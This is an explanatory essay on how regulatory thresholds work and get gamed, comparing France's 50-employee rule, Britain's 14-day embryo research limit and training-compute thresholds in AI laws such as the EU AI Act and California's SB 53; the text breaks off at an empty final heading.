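To find out whether firms really behave like this, an economist needs to know how many there would be at each size without the threshold. In many countries firm sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^(−β). If both the size and the number of firms are plotted on logarithmic scales, a power law appears as a straight line with slope −β. The measurement has four steps:

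1. Count the firms at each size.
2. Fit a straight line on logarithmic scales to sizes well away from 50, leaving out those that the threshold may have distorted.
3. Extend the line across the omitted sizes to estimate how many firms there would be without the threshold.
4. Compare the excess of firms just below 50 with the shortfall just above it.

If the law's only effect is that some firms keep themselves at 49 employees, the excess of firms just below the threshold should match the shortfall above it. If there are fewer firms than expected even at much larger sizes, a continuing cost per worker may be making all of those firms smaller.

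In 2018, 1,213 firms reported 49 employees on their tax returns and only 537 reported 50, a drop of 56 per cent. With β at 1.8, the value economists have estimated for French manufacturing, a smooth distribution would drop by about 4 per cent. The counts come from *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), an evaluation for the French government.

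### What the threshold seemed to cost

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of the damage, using tax records from 1995 to 2007 and a model in which better managers run larger firms. In the model, some managers who would otherwise employ a little over 50 people stay at 49, and those who cross the threshold hire fewer people than they would without the duties.

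The main estimate is that the duties act like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and that few firms have between 50 and about 59 workers. Firms also seemed to stay just below the threshold. In an average year, 12 per cent of firms with exactly 49 workers had the same number the year before, compared with 4 per cent at 47 and 2 per cent at 52. Firms just under 50 were unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if good managers were limiting growth to avoid the duties.

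Garicano and colleagues calculated that the duties cost France 3.4 per cent of its national income. Most of that loss depends on wages being slow to fall, so that workers lose jobs instead of taking lower pay. If wages adjusted freely, the loss would be 1.3 per cent. The tax estimate ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent, depending on how quickly they assumed extra workers become less productive as a firm grows. They found no sign that workers accepted lower wages in exchange for the added protections, but said the protections might have benefits outside the firm, such as lower public spending on healthcare after accidents.

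### Smaller firms or smaller numbers?

All this assumes that a firm reporting 49 employees has 49. Employers report that number on an annex to the tax return, and it does not affect their tax bill. They must also list every worker in payroll records for social security, where mistakes carry heavy fines. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from the payroll records using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared.

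Few employers reported exactly the right number of workers at any size, so some of the errors were innocent. But the share who reported too few rose from about 50 to 70 per cent as true size reached 50. Firms with 50 workers were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so reported totals came to 49 more often than careless counting would explain.

Declaring a lower number also seems to have helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with one jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when the true size did, even though the legal duty depended on a different measure. That measure was the number of full-time equivalent workers over a period of months, which is hard to calculate and which employers do not publish. A trade union searching for firms that ought to have a council could usually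 see only the declared number. Askenazy and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the declared number came to determine whether the duty applied, and that labour inspectors did not use better data to correct it.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting explained much, since lying to the authorities can bring fines and even prison. They also obtained similar tax estimates from payroll data, because their method relies more on the lower number of firms at all sizes above 50 than on the spike. This answers the objection that their estimate measures only false reports. But they also assume that firms above 50 bear the cost of the duties, which the works council figures contradict. If many firms escape the duties, the loss of national income is probably smaller than 3.4 per cent, and the loss to workers who should have had a council is larger than anyone had assumed. Firms that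 under-reported also kept growing about as fast as similar firms that didn't.

Mikayelyan and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that payroll data contain no marked spike at 49 employees, and noted that a third of tax returns leave the number of employees blank. They did find a broader bulge. They fitted a line to firms with 12 to 150 workers, leaving out those with 30 to 70, and found on average about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 workers than the line predicted. If all these extra firms had grown past the threshold, France would have had 15 per cent more firms with 50 or more employees in 2018.

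That bulge is weak evidence of bunching, because the inference assumes that the true distribution is a straight line, and the notch gives a firm of 30 little reason to stop hiring. Growth figures offer some support for bunching. Of firms with 46 to 49 workers in 2015, 39 per cent had reached 50 three years later, while 48 per cent of those with 56 to 59 had reached 60. Mikayelyan and colleagues call the effect modest and want interviews with employers to explain it.

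Mikayelyan and colleagues also looked for ways firms might grow without adding to their official headcount. They found no sign near the threshold that firms were splitting into subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines or relying more on apprentices and interns. One reason may be that French law has its own form of aggregation, which lets a court treat several related companies as one "economic and social unit" and add their workers together. The researchers could not test for subcontracting. An earlier study found that industrial firms used it between 1984 and 2003 to expand while avoiding thresholds.

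### The five-year rule

In May 2019 France passed the PACTE law on business growth, partly to make thresholds less of a deterrent. From January 2020 the law grouped most of them at 11, 50 and 250 employees. Previously, many duties began once a firm had spent 12 months above the line within three years. Now a threshold counts only once a firm has met or passed it for "five consecutive calendar years" (statute quoted in Soulier Avocats' *Loi Pacte*). If the firm then spends one full calendar year below it, the count starts again.

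The five-year rule did not change when a firm must widen the powers of its staff representative body. France created this body in 2017, before the PACTE law, by merging works councils and health and safety committees, and a firm must set one up at 11 employees. According to the Assemblée nationale, a firm that stays above 50 employees for 12 consecutive months has one further year to give the body wider powers.

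The delay helps an employer who takes on extra people for a large order and doesn't know whether the work will last. But the reset creates a new way to avoid the duties. In the earlier example, a firm that stays at 60 workers earns €55,000 a year more than it did at 49, but only €15,000 more once all the duties apply, because they cost €40,000. If it could postpone every duty, it could keep 60 workers for four years, drop to 49 for the fifth, and begin again, gaining an average of €44,000 a year without ever paying for the duties. Dismissing and rehiring 11 people would reduce that gain, but a firm of 51 would have to dismiss only two. While the bill was before parliament, the deputies El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher warned of such multi-year strategies in *Amendement no 520* and proposed cutting the five years to three, but they never moved the amendment.

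The early results do not show whether the deputies were right. In 2018 tax returns, firms declaring 50 or 51 employees were 41 per cent as numerous as those declaring 48 or 49. By 2022 the figure had risen to 52 per cent, but a smooth distribution would put it at about 93 per cent. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that employers may now be less anxious about the threshold, or that they have corrected their figures because the social security office began sending them an official headcount in 2018. The payroll data show no effect of the reform, but they end in 2022. A firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 would not have owed the postponed duties until 2025, so the data do not cover the years in which firms would have most reason to shrink.

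A bill in the French Senate would raise the threshold from 50 to 100 employees and require an evaluation of the 2019 reform. Employers would then have a reason to report no more than 99 employees, and unless officials improved their checks, they could misreport as easily as before.

### Control, reward and checks

The French records come close to an experiment on why people game thresholds. The tax returns and payroll records cover the same firms, under the same law, with the same jump in duties at 50 employees, but only the tax returns have a spike at 49. Employers fully control the number on the tax form, and nobody checks it. They have much less control over the payroll records, because each worker's pension depends on them and the authorities can fine an employer who leaves somebody out.

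A large jump in consequences at a threshold gives people a reason to stay below it if they can. Hiring a fiftieth worker can bring duties that cost an employer tens of thousands of euros. A cash report has almost no effect on honest depositors, so most have no good reason to avoid it, but it could lead to prison for someone hiding drug money. Raising the threshold to $30,000 would change the size of launderers' deposits, but it would not reduce their incentive to stay below it.

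Checks are weak when the person enforcing a rule cannot see the whole quantity being measured. An American bank sees only its own share of a customer's cash, and a French union sees only the headcount the employer has declared. Congress responded by punishing attempts to stay below the line, which also hurt lawful businesses. France has an easier remedy because the state already holds the payroll records. If inspectors used them to count workers, as Askenazy and colleagues suggest, an employer who wanted to stay at 49 would have to limit hiring, since underreporting would no longer work.

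## The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1990, when the British Parliament banned laboratories from growing a human embryo for more than 14 days, embryos outside the body survived for less than half that time. French employers could reach the 50-worker threshold whenever business was good enough, but scientists came close to the 14-day limit only in 2016. The limit's history therefore shows what can happen to a threshold when technology makes it possible to reach.

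### Why the committee chose 14 days

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Four years later the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend laws on the new techniques. Research on embryos divided the committee's sixteen members more than any other subject. Three opposed all such research, and another four opposed creating embryos for it. The public seemed hostile too. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin (2019) found a tally in the committee's files of 284 letters against experiments on embryos and eight in support of IVF.

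In the Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), the majority asked how people ought to treat an embryo, without trying to settle when life or personhood begins. They concluded that scientists could use an embryo for research under licence if nothing else would serve the purpose. They then needed a time limit, but development is continuous and each stage depends on the one before, so they found no single biological stage at which research had to stop. They still thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

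Medical and scientific bodies had suggested several stopping points:

| Days after fertilisation | What happens | Who favoured it as a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The embryo begins to implant in the womb | Some groups that gave evidence |
| 11–13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 | No separate event | British Medical Association |
| 17 | The nervous system starts to form | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
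| 22–23 | The neural tube, which becomes the spinal cord, begins to close | People who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

The committee based its limit on the appearance of the primitive streak, which is not in the table. The streak is a ridge of cells that forms on day 14 or 15 on the embryonic disc, the plate of cells from which the body grows. Occasionally two streaks form on one disc and produce identical twins, but this is the last point at which an embryo can split into twins. The committee therefore treated the streak as "the beginning of individual development". Most authorities put its appearance at about day 15, and the committee wanted research to end before then. It recommended making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in a laboratory beyond 14 days, not counting time spent frozen.

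### The biology and the number

Biologists can determine when the streak appears and when twinning ends, but not why either event should matter morally. A flatworm that can be cut into two worms is still one worm beforehand, so an early embryo could be an individual even though it can still twin. Anyone who thinks an embryo has full human rights from fertilisation would reject every limit in the table. BMJ's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (2021) calls the committee's solution "a clever fudge" between views that nobody could reconcile.

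Even people who accept the streak as the right marker have no strong reason to prefer 14 days to 13 or 15. A staff paper for the committee's November 1983 meeting, quoted by Franklin, had already described the proposed cut-off points as "somewhat arbitrary" because a technical breakthrough could overturn their rationale. Many of them depended on how long laboratories could then keep an embryo alive. The streak gave the committee a reason that would still apply when laboratories improved.

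Warnock later agreed in part with critics who called the limit arbitrary. In an essay for PET, the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that campaigns for embryo research, she wrote that the committee had chosen a number of days because "everyone can count up to 14", though it had not picked 14 at random. A rule that required an expert to examine each embryo would have been much harder to enforce. In PET's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*, she credited the fixed number with getting the law through Parliament.

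### From one report to many countries

Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, research on an embryo must stop after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The Act also set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses laboratories and inspects their records.

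The 14-day limit predates the Warnock Committee. Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces it to a 1979 report for the US government, which suggested allowing research up to the 14th day. Congress never made the limit law, although American scientists still use it as a guide. No international code sets a limit, but many countries, especially in Europe and North America, adopted some version of the 14-day rule. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* names the United States, Japan, China and the Netherlands among them. These rules differ in legal force, since growing an embryo for 15 days is a crime in Britain but breaks only a professional convention in much of the United States.

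### When laboratories reached the limit

For decades the limit barely restricted researchers, because embryos did not survive that long in the laboratory. PET's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* puts their survival before 2016 at five to six days at most. *Using human embryos in research* cites a record of nine days from 2003, still five days short of the limit. The Warnock Committee had considered whether scientists might one day grow a child entirely outside the womb, and judged such developments to be "well into the future".

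In 2016 Shahbazi and colleagues, working with the biologist Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at Cambridge, grew human embryos to day 13. A team at Rockefeller University published similar work at the same time. The Cambridge team ended its experiment because of the internationally accepted 14-day limit, not because the embryos had died.

The Cambridge experiment showed that embryos could reach day 13, and the limit itself prevents British scientists from testing how much longer they would survive. Some later accounts, including the BMJ article, state that scientists could grow embryos for more than 14 days from 2016, which the experiment did not show. The HFEA considers it "increasingly possible" to go beyond 14 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, a page last updated in December 2026, says only that advances "may" make this possible.

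The limit may also discourage work that would end before day 14. Sarah Norcross, the director of PET, argues that permission and funding are harder to get for projects that come anywhere near 14 days. Her charity wants a longer limit, so she has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible because a scientist who miscounts by a day risks prosecution. If Norcross is right, the effective limit is a little below 14 days, whereas the effective speed limit on British roads is above the posted one.

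### The case for 28 days

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stopped listing the growth of embryos past 14 days as prohibited research. According to Bristows' *Human embryo research*, the new guidelines recommended public engagement to inform any change in regulation. The guidelines could not override national law, so growing embryos past 14 days remained illegal in Britain.

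The public engagement soon followed, with a 2023 public dialogue that HDBI, a group of developmental biologists, helped to commission. Most participants supported some extension or change to the limit. They had spent hours learning about the research from scientists, so they may not think like the rest of the public, and the organisers had an interest in the result. But polls in 2017 and 2022 had also found the public open to a longer limit, according to PET.

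In November 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days. Supporters hope that studying embryos in their third and fourth weeks will help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders. Briefly's *Human embryo research*, an extract from an article in favour of the change, identifies the closure of the neural tube as a clear and visible new place to stop, before neurons and sensation develop.

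Extending the limit to 28 days would change the moral reason for it as well as its position. An embryo on day 20 can no longer become twins, so the Warnock Committee's argument would protect it. The case for 28 days assumes that the capacity for sensation matters more than individuality, a view the committee heard and did not adopt. Scientists want the extra two weeks because technology has improved, but Parliament would also have to decide that the original reason for stopping at 14 days was mistaken or is no longer strong enough.

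The new reason might support further extensions. The committee noted that the nervous system probably starts to function much later than the neural tube closes, so anyone concerned only with pain could argue for a limit well beyond 28 days. Supporters could reply that setting the limit at the neural tube's closure deliberately leaves a safety margin. That reply would be more convincing if they committed to it before laboratories could grow embryos to day 28.

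Parliament has not changed the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research* describes an independent review, begun in early 2025, of the science, ethics, public attitudes and options for reform. More than 100 people took part in the review's citizens' summit, announced in February 2026. The Council planned to publish its findings that summer (Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule project FAQs*), but in December its public pages still described the future of the rule as an open question.

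The Netherlands has kept the 14-day limit while relaxing another restriction on embryo research. On 10 November 2026 its Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research. Previously, they could use only embryos left over from IVF. Darroch's *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research* (2026) quotes a senator who opposed opening the door to "a sliding scale". Opponents on the Warnock Committee had made the same argument against creating embryos for research. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the Dutch law keeps the 14-day maximum and bans placing the embryos in a womb. The law will take effect on a date to be set by royal decree, according to *Niederlande*.

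### Embryo models

Scientists can now study early development using stem-cell-based embryo models, which resemble early embryos but are grown from stem cells without fertilisation. Whether a 14-day limit covers these models depends on how the law defines an embryo.

Counting days also works badly for embryo models, though it was a good proxy for development when every embryo came from an egg and a sperm. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the British limit runs from when the process of creating the embryo began. If a model resembled a six-day embryo when scientists assembled it and then developed at the normal pace, it would resemble a 20-day embryo after 14 days in the laboratory. The primitive streak would be a better guide, but a model can develop some later features without forming a normal streak.

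Australian law defines embryos more broadly, including some entities that could develop as far as the primitive streak, regardless of how scientists made them. According to a commentary in PoliticsHome, a legal interpretation of this kind effectively halted research on embryo models in Australia.

In Britain, scientists and ethicists instead wrote a voluntary code of practice for embryo models, published in 2024. The code bans transferring a model into a womb but sets no single time limit. Researchers must justify how long they want to grow each model, and an oversight committee reviews the project. Scientists therefore regulate their own work on models, whereas the British limit on embryos is backed by criminal law. The ISSCR's separate guidance for models also forbids placing them in a womb and requires review of the research.

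A code can adapt as embryo models improve, but it depends on public confidence in the scientists who run it. The PoliticsHome commentary warns that a minister or court could suddenly classify the models as embryos if research moved faster than the public would accept. It asks Parliament to distinguish the two in law before that happens. That distinction will become harder to defend if models come to develop as embryos do, because scientists would then be allowed to grow a model for 20 days but required to destroy an embryo at 14, even though the two differed only in origin.

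Other proposals focus on what a stem-cell-based embryo model can do. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) introduces an ethical framework for this research from the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) examines the possibility that France will address these models in the next update of its bioethics law.

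### Did the limit hold?

On a favourable reading, the limit made embryo research politically possible and then changed only through open debate. According to Franklin, the British system has lasted because the public accepts controversial research in exchange for strict supervision. The scientists who grew embryos to day 13 stopped there, and those who wanted more time asked regulators and the public for it. Because scientists had obeyed the rule for three decades, people may have been more willing to trust them with a longer limit.

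A sceptic would reply that the rule was easy to obey while nobody could break it. Within five years of the 2016 experiments, the main scientific society in the field had dropped its prohibition, and within eight years the British regulator wanted to double the limit to 28 days. That is about two weeks beyond what the experiments achieved, so the change would give scientists another long period in which the rule barely restricted them.

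The sceptic is right that compliance before 2016 is almost no evidence of restraint. But in those years the limit also helped persuade Parliament to allow the research, and the limit could do this without stopping any experiments. The decade since 2016 is better evidence of restraint, though still weak. British law has not changed, but this may reflect a crowded parliamentary timetable as much as commitment to the limit.

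Researchers could learn more by comparing countries. If laboratories with the skill and private money to continue also stop at day 14 where no law requires it, the convention itself has some effect. If they continue, the threat of prosecution probably explains much of the restraint in Britain. The HFEA could also ask laboratories which projects they abandoned because of the limit, to measure how much research it prevents.

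The most informative test of the limit would come if Parliament rejected the extension after scientists had shown what they could learn from it. If laboratories still complied for years, the limit would have held even though it meant giving up that knowledge. If Parliament adopts 28 days, the equivalent test will come when an embryo can survive to day 28 and scientists have a good reason to continue to day 29.

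## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Several recent laws identify the most powerful AI models by their training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so the model may stay below a threshold that lawmakers expected it to cross. Technical progress had the opposite effect on the 14-day limit on embryo research, where better laboratory methods brought scientists up to the limit.

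### Estimating training compute

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns by predicting text that its developer has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard estimate of the computation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the estimate includes only these active parameters.

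Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

1. Multiplying 200 billion by 20 trillion gives 4 × 10²⁴.
2. Multiplying that by 6 gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This amount of compute falls between the European Union's line of 10²⁵ and California's line of 10²⁶. To cross California's line, the developer would have to train the same model on more than 83 trillion tokens. The model's abilities do not jump at that point, so the line is arbitrary in the same way as a speed limit. Lawmakers have also used only whole powers of ten, so moving a line to the next power changes it tenfold, whereas road authorities change speed limits by 5 mph at a time.

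### What each line triggers

President Biden set the first prominent compute threshold in an executive order of October 2023. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the federal government about their training and safety tests. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the main threshold was above existing models and meant for the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since adopted the same number.

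| Law | Line (FLOP) | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Report training and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish model reports, report critical incidents; more above $500 million revenue | In force |
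| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, plus yearly outside audits of large developers | Signed July 2026 |

The EU's threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its test results and number of users. The threshold is therefore less decisive in the EU than in the American laws.

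California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) bases a developer's duties on both training compute and company size, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These larger companies face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature's *CA SB53*.

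Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, partly because he doubted that regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation. A group of experts he convened then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 built on its recommendations. The compute line stayed, but legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute line, and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Bargaining determined much of the result, as it did with Kentucky's five-year line for mortgages.

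The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), so a company cannot avoid them by moving its offices out of state. A more recent federal order from President Trump sets up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" but gives no number, leaving the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much compute qualifies.

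### How later training counts

After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to success. SB 53 adds the computation for these later stages to the total, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) notes. If the developer in the example spent 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.04 × 10²⁶ and exceed California's threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. Banks apply a similar rule when they add up one customer's cash deposits over a day.

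The EU also adds up the stages, including computation that the developer used to generate artificial training data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, which would be 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model in the example. This threshold spares a small firm that adapts a large model for, say, legal work.

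Aggregation is harder to apply to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keeps it for internal use, and sells a smaller model distilled from it using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 covers the large model, but the law's definition doesn't clearly add the large model's computation to the small one's total. Customers could then get much of the large model's ability from a model below the threshold.

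### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that training compute is the best measure available for deciding which models regulators should examine first. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and so have had more potential to cause harm. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and outsiders can in principle check it. Heim and Koessler think regulators should test a model before deciding what its developer must do about a risk, rather than rely on compute alone. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), also defend compute as an initial filter that leads to closer examination.

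A filter's main advantage is that it spares most developers the expense of testing. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a regulator without a filter would have to require expensive tests of dangerous capabilities on every new model, which many start-ups could not afford. As a hypothetical example, if developers released 1,000 models in a year, ten of them above the threshold, and a full set of tests cost $500,000 per model, testing every model would cost $500 million and testing only those ten would cost $5 million.

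That saving is worthwhile only if the other 990 models are unlikely to be dangerous. This was a reasonable assumption in 2024, when the leading language models were consistently those with the most training compute. Other filters would have worked less well. A model's number of users, for example, is known only after release, when the model may already have done harm.

Using compute as a filter also changes how serious its errors are. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some tests and paperwork but can still release it. Missing a dangerous model below the line is worse, because nobody is required to look for the danger. The EU can correct both kinds of error by examining individual models, while California would have to change its law.

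### The case against compute

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, set out the main objections in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, about a year after GPT-4 appeared. He starts from the fact that companies want to use less compute. Compute costs money, so AI developers already have a reason to reduce it, and a legal threshold adds another. By contrast, American banks generally still want to grow, although the law regulates them more strictly as they do and they may dislike the extra rules. French employers near 50 workers are in a similar position to the banks.

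Ball also gave examples of how quickly developers were making models more efficient. Cohere had released a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Researchers at Sakana AI had merged existing models into a better one without training anything from scratch, which took very little computation. A threshold based on training compute would hardly detect a model improved in this way.

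His second objection was that computation was getting cheaper. One rack of Nvidia's new chips could do as much as a building-sized supercomputer from two years earlier, so an amount of computation that only the richest companies could afford would soon be within reach of many others. Ball concluded that legislators had two bad choices. They could keep raising the threshold to follow the leading models, in which case smaller developers would soon match today's dangerous abilities while staying below it, or they could leave it alone, in which case it would eventually cover much of the industry.

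Better algorithms let capable models stay below a fixed compute threshold, while cheaper chips let more developers cross it, including with models that are no longer especially powerful. Mondaq reports a forecast that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a handful in mid-2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This growth would not show that the threshold still covers the models that matter, since some dangerous models could fall below it.

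Defenders of compute lines can accept most of this and still want a filter. Transformer proposes that regulators raise the line if the models above it turn out to be safe, but acknowledges that better algorithms might be a reason to lower it, because they will probably let smaller models acquire dangerous abilities. This leaves Ball's dilemma partly unanswered, because one number cannot both rise with the newest models and keep covering older abilities as they require less compute. A regulator could use two separate lines, or could drop the older models from the filter once tests had shown what they can do.

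In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan later proposed regulating companies instead of individual models. For example, the law could apply to a company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. This avoids part of the problem, since a company that saves on one training run often spends the money on more research. But a small company could still build a dangerous model, and a company that only copied others' methods might spend very little.

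### Computation spent when a model runs

Training compute also excludes inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks. Since 2024, developers have increasingly improved results by letting a model work through a problem at length before answering. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this shift could undermine rules based on training compute, depending on whether developers use the extra computation to serve customers or to train better models.

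Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the model in the earlier example, with 200 billion active parameters, would use 2 × 200 billion × 1 million, or 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, to produce a million tokens. A thousand copies that each produced a million tokens would use 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is one sixty-thousandth of the model's training compute, but it could be enough to complete a hard task that the model would otherwise fail.

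Transformer suggests counting inference compute as well as training compute. For a single project, as the example shows, adding the two together would barely change the total. Adding up the inference for every customer would produce a much larger figure, but it would mostly measure how popular the model was. Regulators could more usefully require developers to test a model with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford. They would still need training compute, or some other filter, to decide which models to test.

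### Why Claude models fell below the line

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which he credited largely to better algorithms. Claude models were among the most capable in the world that year, so many of the models that legislators presumably meant to cover were not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

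On McCandlish's account, this is proxy drift rather than avoidance. The difference is whether Anthropic would have trained its models the same way without the legal line, and the cost of computation suggests that it would. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10²⁶ costs about $140 million, and reducing a run from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁵ would save about $28 million. SB 53 mostly requires publishing and reporting, so a developer would probably care far more about saving computation than about avoiding paperwork.

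Developers could have more reason to stay under the threshold if the duties grew. Illinois already requires audits of large developers, and officials in California want continuous testing and the power to shut models down. A developer that expected such rules might stop a training run at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations even though more training would have been worth the money.

Economists would normally look for bunching just below the threshold, as they did with French employers, but that requires training figures for many models, which developers seldom publish. Even a cluster below 10²⁶ would be ambiguous at first, because companies with similar budgets might use similar amounts of compute. A better sign of avoidance would be a developer that cut its training compute just before a threshold took effect while making more use of distillation or other methods the law does not count.

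Better algorithms can carry a model past a line fairly quickly. Suppose that developers need a third as much compute each year to reach a given level of ability (the rate is for illustration only). A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only these amounts later:

| Years from now | Compute for the same ability | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
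| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

At this rate, lowering the compute threshold tenfold keeps it working for about two more years. By comparison, inflation took half a century to reduce the cash-reporting threshold to an eighth of its original real value. Compute can still rank models reasonably well during this time, because a developer using the same algorithms usually gets a better model with more compute. But a fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability each year.

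### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, and wants Congress to pass a federal law on AI safety. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Rules for the most advanced AI would therefore cover developers of much weaker models. Large companies could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones, which would help Anthropic against its competitors.

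Sacks's figure and McCandlish's can both be right, since the largest models in the industry may take 10²⁷ FLOP while most Claude models take less than 10²⁶. Comparing the proposed line with the largest models would then be misleading, because a line at 10²⁶ already misses most of one leading company's releases, and a higher one would miss more. Sacks's point about developers who would fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ is stronger, because some of them may use less efficient methods and have much weaker models than Anthropic's.

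The burden on those developers would depend on the duties imposed. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $14 million before salaries and failed experiments, so the line would not affect hobbyists or most university laboratories. It could affect a start-up with a few dozen employees. Publishing a safety report might cost such a company little, but yearly audits and a permanent testing team could take up a noticeable part of its budget.

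A revenue test like California's would answer much of this objection, since it could reserve the heaviest duties for companies that can afford them. But it would exempt a new laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had no sales. Congress could instead copy the EU and let a developer show that its model lacks dangerous abilities, though a start-up would have to pay for that evidence too.

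Anthropic and Sacks both have reasons to favour their own side. Stricter rules may hurt Anthropic less than its smaller rivals, as Sacks says, but Anthropic's proposal would also bring more of its own models within the law. Its case would be stronger if it published each Claude model's training compute and safety test results. Other people could then judge whether models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP are dangerous enough to justify the change.

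### The attack on Hugging Face

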